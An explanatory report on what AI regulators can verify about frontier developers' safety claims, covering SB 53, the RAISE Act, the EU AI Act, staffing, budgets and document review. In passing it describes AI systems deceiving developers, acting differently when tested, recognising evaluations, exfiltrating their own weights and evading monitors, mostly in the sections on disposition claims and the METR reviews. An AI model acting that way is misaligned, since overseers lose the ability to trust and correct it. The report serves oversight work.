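# What an AI regulator can verify on a fixed budget

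## What AI safety claims are and who checks them

An AI safety claim is a statement that a developer makes about its model, its safeguards or its own conduct, and that someone outside the company might want confirmed. A company might state that it tested whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons, and that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold. The leading companies began publishing such claims voluntarily, but since 2025 several laws have required them from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level.

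A government can write such a duty into law at very little cost, but finding out whether the resulting statements are true can be expensive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach. The state trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to check those disclosures.

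### Verification and false assurance

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification generally as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. For AI, the claims to be checked range from the properties of a training run to the results of safety tests, and the board adds that the checking should not expose the developer's secrets. This definition is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't specify what makes an attestation worth having. For a regulator, it is more useful to define verification strictly, as gathering evidence that would probably have looked different if the claim were false. A letter from the developer's head of safety mostly fails that standard, because a company that had cut corners would send much the same letter. Test logs that an outsider can match against computing bills are better evidence.

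A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Suppose a regulator is 70% confident that a claim is true, and has a check that true claims pass 95% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) A pass multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by the ratio

P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false).

If a check passes 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones, the ratio of the two rates is about 1.2, and a pass raises the regulator's confidence in a claim only from 70% to about 73%. If it passes just 10% of false claims, the ratio is 9.5 and confidence rises to about 96%. Both results are reported as "passed", so a legislator or customer cannot easily tell them apart.

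False assurance occurs when a check passes even though the claim is false. It can do more damage than having no check, because people who would otherwise have stayed wary rely on the result. The UN board points out that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for the companies that built them, so a developer can make a false claim in good faith.

### Five kinds of claim

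Safety claims can be sorted into five kinds by the evidence that would expose a false one. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a provision relevant to each. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, sets out what a "large" frontier developer must put in writing. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

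Process claims are statements that the company followed its own policy. Under SB 53, every large developer publishes a frontier AI framework, its written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. With each new model, it also publishes a transparency report summarising the steps it took to follow that framework. Processes tend to leave traces such as minutes, messages and timestamps, so a company that makes a false process claim usually has to forge a record or leave a gap that somebody could find.

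A capability claim is a statement that the model cannot do some dangerous thing. The framework has to describe the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the transparency report has to summarise how the model compared with them. One danger the statute names is expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Although a single success refutes a capability claim, confirming one is hard because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester was not skilled or patient enough.

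Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer can no longer argue that it is safe because of what it cannot do. The developer must instead make a safeguard claim, which is a claim that its protections block misuse. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company applies its mitigations and how it reviews their adequacy before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. A safeguard claim that is true at release can be false a month later if someone has found a way around the filter.

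Disposition claims are about what a model will do of its own accord, above all that it will not deceive or disobey the people in charge of it. SB 53 addresses these claims indirectly. It requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, regular summaries (quarterly, unless they set another reasonable schedule) of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Their frameworks must cover the possibility that a model circumvents oversight. A summary that rates the catastrophic risk as low is therefore at least partly a claim about the model's disposition. Such claims are probably the hardest kind to confirm, because a model inclined to deceive might still behave well in tests, and the UN board judged interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to other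 parties.

The remaining kind is the activity claim, in which a company states what it has trained and what it runs. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that says it is below that threshold is making an activity claim that determines whether the law applies to it. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, first by 1 January 2027, and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

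The UN board lists some properties that outsiders could verify now or in the near future: the amount and allocation of computing power, the location of the hardware, the origin of training data, and compliance with protocols for safety tests and mitigations. These are all activity or process claims. A regulator might therefore learn a good deal about what a company did but little about what its model is like, which is what most people want to know.

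### Who does the checking

The outsiders who check these claims include regulators and auditors. A regulator is a public body with legal powers, such as the European Commission's AI Office or California's Attorney General. It can compel answers and seek penalties for false ones. An auditor is an independent party that checks a company against a standard, often the company's own framework. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois became the first state to require developers to hire an auditor every year, under an act its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Those audits start in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

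The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects signatories to have independent external evaluators test each new frontier model. Companies may sign the Code as a way of complying with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the evaluation organisation METR, notes an exception for models that count as "similarly safe or safer".

A clean result means different things in an audit and an evaluation. An auditor can correctly find that a company ran every test in its framework without learning whether those tests would have caught anything. An evaluator can discover a dangerous ability but not know whether the company's management was aware of it.

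Regulators can also use outside evaluators. The AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission judges their independence. Among other things, the Commission must consider any contract between the expert and the model's provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but could be awkward in practice, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models have often gained it by working for the companies that make them.

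### How much the checker sees

Testers can have three broad levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internals or logs. With white-box access, the tester sees everything, including the weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds.

The level of access limits which claims a test can check. Suppose a tester with black-box access asks a model for help with a pathogen and gets a refusal. The model may lack the knowledge (a capability claim), a safeguard may have blocked the answer (a safeguard claim), or the model may have the knowledge and be withholding it (a fact about its disposition). The tester cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

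The Code of Practice partly addresses this problem. As Kodama and Chen summarise it, adequate access may include the model's activations (its internal values as it runs), its logits (the raw scores it gives each possible next word or word fragment) and its written chain of thought. It may also include a version with most of the guardrails removed, which helps to distinguish what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. It also makes deeper access conditional on the model's security, which gives developers some room to refuse.

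The Commission can go further when it uses its formal powers. Under the implementing regulation, it may request access to source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure and the means to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging of what the Commission does, since a provider that can read the regulator's test questions could prepare its next model for them.

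### What the law lets overseers demand

**European Union.** The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2026. It exercises them through the AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm publication, notes that providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 91 of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, after consulting the board of member-state representatives, if the information gathered is insufficient to judge compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, in particular after the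 Act's scientific panel has raised an alert. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request corrective measures, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that this is more than €9 billion for a company like Alphabet. The same maximum applies to companies that withhold information or refuse access, although Christoph reports a lower cap for them that does not appear in Article 101. This helps a small regulator considerably, because proving that a company refused to hand over a model is much easier than proving that the model is dangerous.

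Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of infringement and before it opens formal proceedings. It has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The Commission can therefore still challenge a claim years after release if nobody had time to examine it then.

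Under Articles 91 to 93, the AI Office "may" use its powers, but it has no duty to evaluate any particular model. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the office's preferred first tool is the "technical compliance dialogue", a conversation with the provider. Christoph, writing before the powers began, thought it would be more revealing whether the office routinely sent information requests to every signatory or waited for something to go wrong. He also judged the office badly under-resourced for its mandate.

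**California.** SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the critical safety incident reports that developers file. It doesn't require any public body to review other safety evidence from companies. Developers must file a report within 15 days of discovering an incident, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office may also review reports from the public. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to file a required report, failing to follow one's own framework and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

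The ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so the Attorney General must do more than show that a claim is false. Process claims are easier to enforce, because a large developer that departs from its own framework has broken the law whatever it believed. The same rule gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI was campaigning against the use of SB 53 as a national template, but the law's text largely supports its objection. The trigger for the one mandatory review is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as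 a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A "catastrophic" risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model against its own developer can count without any injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside SB 53. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes a formal investigation of what the department calls the Hugging Face incident, named after the platform for sharing AI models, and a subpoena served on OpenAI in late September. This scrutiny came after an incident, and nothing in SB 53 would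 have required a public body to examine the company's claims beforehand.

**New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53 in most respects. The main institutional difference is a dedicated office, with rulemaking authority, within the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Fees on developers will pay for the office, and developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, even if they only reasonably believe that one has occurred (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). As in California, an incident triggers the report, but the report should arrive sooner.

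The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million. The new office can impose a smaller penalty itself, after notice and a hearing. This penalty is $1,000 for each day a company fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

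The law firm Akerman concluded that neither New York nor California yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework, though New York's office might create one through its rulemaking. The AI Office in Brussels already has the legal means to inspect almost any part of a model, and has to decide which inspections are worth the effort. All of these bodies face much the same practical question of which safety claims they can confirm with fixed money and staff, which they can only spot-check, and which they must take on trust.

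## What AI oversight bodies have to spend

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers over frontier models, but it is hard to say how many people it has to use them. During 2026, officials and journalists gave figures of 36, about 40, 71 and more than 140. These figures can all be right because they count different groups.

### The EU AI Office

Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports an answer that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave to a Polish member of the European Parliament in June. She said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The other hundred or so do many kinds of work. The Commission's description of the office mentions lawyers and administrative assistants alongside technology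 specialists, and the office promotes AI innovation as well as regulating AI.

Two units matter most for checking developers' claims. The regulation unit handles compliance, and the safety unit looks at how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Together they employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A few days before enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, which is almost certainly the safety unit. A few vacancies or a different counting date would explain why this count is 36 rather than "over 40". The regulation unit would then have roughly 30 to 35 people.

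The figures for new staff probably overlap too. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), reported that 38 more people would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis reported that the Commission expects about 40 more contract posts across the two units to become available during 2027. The two reports appeared at about the same time and their numbers nearly match, so they probably describe the same recruitment. If so, the two units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027, provided the Commission fills every post. Adding both 38 and 40 to the existing 71 gives nearly 150, which is probably too high.

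The office has been growing, but more slowly than it planned. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament and a persistent critic of the office's staffing, counted around 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the Act. The AI news publication Transformer reported in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that the office had more than 125 staff by September 2025 and hoped to recruit 35 more by the end of that year. In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that it planned to hire 53 more. Virkkunen's answer in June 2026 implies a net gain of only about 15 since September 2025.

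Its duties have grown as well. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities in 2025. A later amendment to the Act made the office responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Christoph warned before the amendment passed that these additions would worsen the shortage. Some of the new staff will therefore do this added work, so the number available to examine frontier models may rise by much less than 40.

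The budget is harder to establish than the headcount. Transformer cites €46.5 million ($55 million), a figure from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. That figure covers the whole office and predates the enforcement powers, so the amount available for checking models is presumably much smaller.

### Why the office hires slowly

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. EU job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU salaries are taxed at low rates. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven-figure packages, and a few have received hundreds of millions of dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales make it hard to compete for people from the private sector.

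The hiring procedure makes this worse. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure, apparently informal, to keep a balance among 27 nationalities. Europe has few AI specialists, and many of them prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. At least two members of the office left for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025.

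Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in September 2025. Politis named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser in its report on the start of enforcement in August 2026.

Higher salaries alone would not fix all this. The UK institute pays above normal civil-service rates, but it also hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The EU could copy the faster procedure fairly cheaply, but dropping the citizenship rule would be a bigger political step.

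### The estimate of 160 staff

The most widely quoted staffing target for the AI Office comes from the think tank Pour Demain. Christoph reports that Pour Demain judged the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph gives no workload calculation for the number, such as hours per evaluation multiplied by the number of models, so it is safest to treat it as an informed judgement about scale. Voss had asked for at least 200 people in the regulation and safety units alone.

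Supervising general-purpose models involves lawyers and compliance staff as well as evaluators, so the fairer baseline for the office is probably the 71 people in both units. That is a little under half of what Pour Demain recommends, and the posts planned for 2027 would bring it to about two thirds. The usual comparison is misleading because it counts only 36 officials. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item, compares those 36 with the 160 staff that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for in an open letter.

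Virkkunen's answer to Parliament is the closest to an official reply. She cited the technical backgrounds of the safety unit, support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the requirement that companies comply with requests for information and model access from August. The last point is a good one, since a regulator that can compel an answer spends less time negotiating for it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office.

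None of this replaces a permanent staff who know the models well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the evaluation organisation METR employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The safety unit has only slightly more people for a much wider range of risks. A *New York Times* investigation from September found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

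### The British and American testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute is much better resourced, but it cannot compel companies to do anything. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Its initial funding was £100 million, and two later comparisons suggest that it now spends $80 million to $90 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another Associated Press story, puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the American centre's $15 million.

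HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million, or $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury does not say how long the money is meant to last. If the government spread it over three years, the institute's annual budget would rise by roughly 60%.

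Until the autumn of 2026, the American counterpart was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) and ABC News now call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Transformer, the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one. If the British institute still has about 250 people, CAISSI would have 80 or fewer.

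The centre's two budget figures, $10 million and $15 million, are compatible. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund for 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so a $10 million figure from November probably leaves out the loan.

Proposals for 2027 differ by a factor of five. The president's budget asked for $27 million. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million. He then withdrew it and conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. An authorisation only sets a ceiling,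 and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. Negotiations on 2027 funding were continuing in November, with a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

IFP, an American think tank, made the most explicit estimate of the centre's needs by pricing its assigned tasks one by one. It consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with those of similar bodies. It estimates that a limited centre running basic evaluations would cost $26 million a year, and one that could carry out every task would cost $84 million. IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's effort as a share of total government spending. The centre's tasks include international standards work and tracking foreign AI as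 well as testing, so the $84 million covers more than checking American developers' claims.

The centre has problems besides money. The White House removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Reuters, citing a report in *The Information*, wrote in October that three senior officials would move to the White House. Some observers told ABC News that closeness to the White House could bring more prominence and funding, while others feared that officials might soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. A larger budget would give outsiders little assurance if the results stayed secret.

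### State offices and national authorities

Spending in California and New York is harder to estimate. California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General have many duties besides SB 53, so any spending on AI is part of larger budgets. New York's fee-funded office has not started work yet. Published counts of staff dedicated to either law are hard to find, but both states presumably begin with fewer technical staff than Brussels has.

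Under the EU AI Act, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities mostly have other duties. Each member state must name at least one authority to approve the bodies that assess high-risk AI systems, and a market surveillance authority to check systems already on sale. Governments had until August 2025 to choose them. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries out of 27 in March 2026. National authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. They can also ask the Commission's scientific panel for help, so they are more likely to add to the demand for expertise than to relieve it.

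### What the companies can spend

Regulated companies can have far more money than their regulators. Christoph's estimate that a 3% fine on Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion implies annual revenue of more than €300 billion. The AI Office's €46.5 million is about 0.015% of that. Revenue is only a rough guide to spending on frontier models, since Alphabet runs many other businesses, but even a hundredth of it would be more than sixty times what the AI Office has.

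A single pay package of $100 million, at the lower end of the largest that Transformer describes, would cover CAISI's appropriation for ten years. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to HM Treasury. At their full face value, those credits exceed the £120 million that the government is adding to the AI Security Institute, though they presumably cost the companies less.

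A public body doesn't need to match these sums, because checking a test is much cheaper than training a model. But it has to choose what to check, which is easier if it knows how much work a typical budget pays for.

### A reference regulator

The reference regulator is hypothetical, with round numbers close to those of real bodies. It has 40 staff, about as many as the EU's safety unit, and a budget of $15 million a year, the same as the American centre's in 2026. It oversees 6 developers that each make 4 major releases a year.

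Take staff time first. A full-time employee works about 220 days a year after weekends, holidays and leave. Suppose that 60% of those days go to cases and the rest to management, training, recruitment and writing guidance. Then

40 staff × 220 days × 60% = 5,280 person-days of casework.

The money works in a similar way. Pay takes $8 million, or $200,000 a head, and overheads such as offices, secure computers and travel take another $2 million:

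$15 million − $8 million − $2 million = $5 million for computing and contractors.

Dividing both results by 24 releases gives 220 person-days and about $208,000 per release. A team of five could use that time in 44 working days, about nine weeks. If the team split the time and money equally among the five kinds of claim (process, capability, safeguard, disposition and activity), each kind would get 44 person-days and about $42,000.

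These averages are generous in two ways. They assume that staff work only on releases, although an investigation that occupied five people for six months would use 550 person-days, as much as two and a half releases. They also treat all staff as interchangeable. If about 36% of the regulator's staff were technical, as at the UK institute in 2025, only about 80 of the 220 person-days would come from people who could test a model themselves.

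Pay is the assumption most open to challenge. IFP uses a salary of $195,200 for the American centre, the top step of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, so $200,000 looks about right. But IFP then multiplies its salary figure by 1.8, based on the ratio of running costs to salaries at the centre's parent agency, to get about $350,000 per employee. The reference regulator allows only $250,000, including overheads. IFP applies the same rate to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

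The table applies other assumptions to the same $15 million. The EU row applies the 1.8 multiplier to $87,500, the midpoint of the advertised salary range. The industry row assumes $1 million per person, the bottom of the seven-figure range, including overheads.

| Assumption | Staff | Person-days per release | Computing and contractors per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference regulator | 40 | 220 | $208,000 |
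| IFP's cost per head, all 40 staff kept | 40 | 220 | $42,000 |
| IFP's cost per head, about $5 million kept for computing and contractors | 28 | 154 | $217,000 |
| IFP's cost per head and its split between staff and other costs | 33 | 182 | $95,000 |
| EU salaries | 40 | 220 | $363,000 |
| Industry pay | 10 | 55 | $208,000 |

The money for computing and contractors is the less stable of the two results because it is what remains after paying staff. If each of the 40 employees cost $10,000 more, staff costs would rise by $400,000, or 8% of the $5 million. An American regulator that kept all 40 posts would have almost nothing left for running tests. IFP's own split, with contracting at 10% and computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, is probably a better guide to how such a body would divide its money in practice.

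The EU row looks comfortable only if the office can fill its posts at those salaries. If a quarter of them were vacant, the 220 person-days would fall to 165, and the office could spend the unused pay on contractors only if enough qualified ones existed. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators able to assess frontier models as even smaller than the office's own staff.

On the same assumptions, Pour Demain's 160 staff would have 880 person-days for each release. Their pay and overheads alone would come to $40 million a year at the reference regulator's rates, or $56 million at IFP's.

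## Reviewing documents

Reviewing a company's documents takes less staff time than any other check available to the reference regulator, which has 220 person-days for each release. The company has already done most of the work, and the reviewer needs no access to the model. A typical file contains the company's framework and a report on how it applied that framework to one new model. It may also contain a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

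Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a sense of the task. It covers February to July 2026 and runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Its section on misalignment (roughly, models acting on aims their developer did not intend) is structured as a safety case with eight numbered claims, two of which have further supporting claims.

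### How a reviewer works through a report

A reviewer usually starts by looking for gaps. A lawyer or compliance officer with a checklist is better suited to this than an engineer, and Kodama and Chen's guide to the Californian and European rules comes close to being that checklist. The rules overlap only partly. Both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only the EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, and only California's SB 53 covers a model that commits murder, assault, extortion or theft on its own. A company that writes one framework for both could easily satisfy one set of rules and miss a requirement of the other.

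Signatories to the Code must name the attackers they will protect their models against, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. Insiders here include a model that copies out its own weights, so a security plan that deals only with human hackers is incomplete. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. The Commission suggests in its guidelines that they do this with a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the Code. This saves the reviewer some work, but the company decides which of its measures to present as equivalent.

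The reviewer then compares the report with the framework and with earlier reports, and checks it for internal consistency. Between its last two risk reports, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A reviewer comparing them has to work out whether a risk rating changed because the models changed or because the company changed the thresholds. A patient technical generalist can do this if they have the old versions.

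A regulator also needs to check the numbers in a document. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about use of the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR presumably found the mistake because it had seen non-public material, and a reader with only the summary would have had little chance of finding it.

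Judging whether the evidence supports the claim is the hardest part, and it takes people who know the field. METR thought the survey, even when counted correctly, was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also concentrated on full automation and missed the possibility that models could greatly speed up AI research before they could do all of it.

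METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. A regulator should record separately whether it accepts a company's conclusion and whether the company's own evidence is enough to support it. If it records only "conclusion accepted", the company has no reason to bring better evidence next time, when outside evidence might not be available.

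A reviewer also has to check whether the pieces of evidence are independent. In its August report, Anthropic calls unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely". The four supporting claims are weaker, with two lines of evidence making it "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion can be sound if the four lines are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewer starts with a 30% probability of such misalignment and that each line of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent lines bring the probability down to about 0.5%. If all four rest on the same assumption, so that the last three add nothing to the first, it falls only to 12.5%.

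Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the assumption that models do not recognise tests more often than the company believes. A lawyer would be unlikely to notice that, if this assumption is wrong, the company's alignment assessment is weaker than it looks, and some of the record from earlier models probably is too.

The last step is to apply the company's own threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which the estimate was very close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up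 of 1.97. Even a 10% margin of error would give a range of about 1.8 to 2.2.

The public wording was arguably accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When a company reports that it is below a threshold, a reviewer should therefore ask for the central estimate and the range around it. Asking costs almost nothing, and the answer can have legal consequences because frameworks are binding under SB 53.

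### METR's October review

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tested how much reading alone can establish. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

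The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered.

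That reservation matters more to a regulator than the agreement, because it means the report might have read much the same if the risk had been higher. An assurance that depends on what models cannot yet do is also likely to stop being valid soon, perhaps with the next release.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Examples can have this effect because a description of a monitoring system is a safeguard claim, and an account of what happened on a particular occasion is a small test of that claim. A single serious lapse is hard to reconcile with a claim that the monitors catch nearly everything, however thoroughly the company describes them.

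A regulator that read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, and reading the internal version would have taken hardly any longer. In document review, a regulator probably gets the most for its money from the right to see unredacted documents. The AI Office can demand them, but California's Office of Emergency Services receives only summaries.

Outsiders cannot check evidence that a developer shares only with a reviewer, though. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much deeper access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Regulators could copy this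 practice cheaply. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewer's reading of the hidden evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### What a review costs

Published reviews are a poor guide to the hours a review takes. METR's October review appeared 67 days after Anthropic's report. If all three authors had worked on it full-time throughout that period, they would have spent about 140 person-days, but that estimate is far too high for a lightweight review of one section.

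Building an estimate from the steps is more useful. If the file is about as long as Anthropic's report, and specialists get through 30 pages a day while taking notes and following up references, each specialist needs about six days. Two should read it, because few people can judge both a biology experiment and an argument about training. The other figures in the table are rough judgements about the work involved.

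| Step | Who does it | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Check for missing contents | Lawyer or compliance officer | 2 |
| Compare with the framework and earlier reports | Technical generalist | 3 |
| Judge whether the evidence supports the claims | Two technical specialists | 12 |
| Apply the company's thresholds | One specialist, one lawyer | 2 |
| Question the company and write up the findings | One specialist, one lawyer | 6 |
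| Total | | 25 |

For the reference regulator's 24 releases a year, this comes to

24 × 25 = 600 person-days, or about 11% of the 5,280 available.

The regulator can therefore review the documents for every release and keep 195 of its 220 person-days per release for other checks. Document review takes a larger share of technical staff's time, because they do about 19 of the 25 days per release, or 456 days a year. If technical staff provide 36% of casework time, as they would with the UK institute's 2025 staffing, the regulator has only about 1,900 technical staff days a year, and document review takes 24% of them.

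A reviewer who already knows a company's framework should work faster on its next release. If the first release from each of the 6 developers took 25 days and the other 18 releases took 15 days each, the total would fall to 420 person-days, or 8%. But a review often turns into a long exchange. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation, and the report and the review each went through several revisions. If such exchanges added ten days per release, the total would rise to 840 person-days, or 16%.

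AI models might reduce these figures, but it is too early to count on it. Anthropic's August report includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the misalignment assessment. A regulator would need a measurement of how many real faults such a model catches and misses, and published results of that kind are hard to find. A regulator could produce some itself by giving a model old reports with known faults, such as the miscounted survey answer, and checking which faults it catches.

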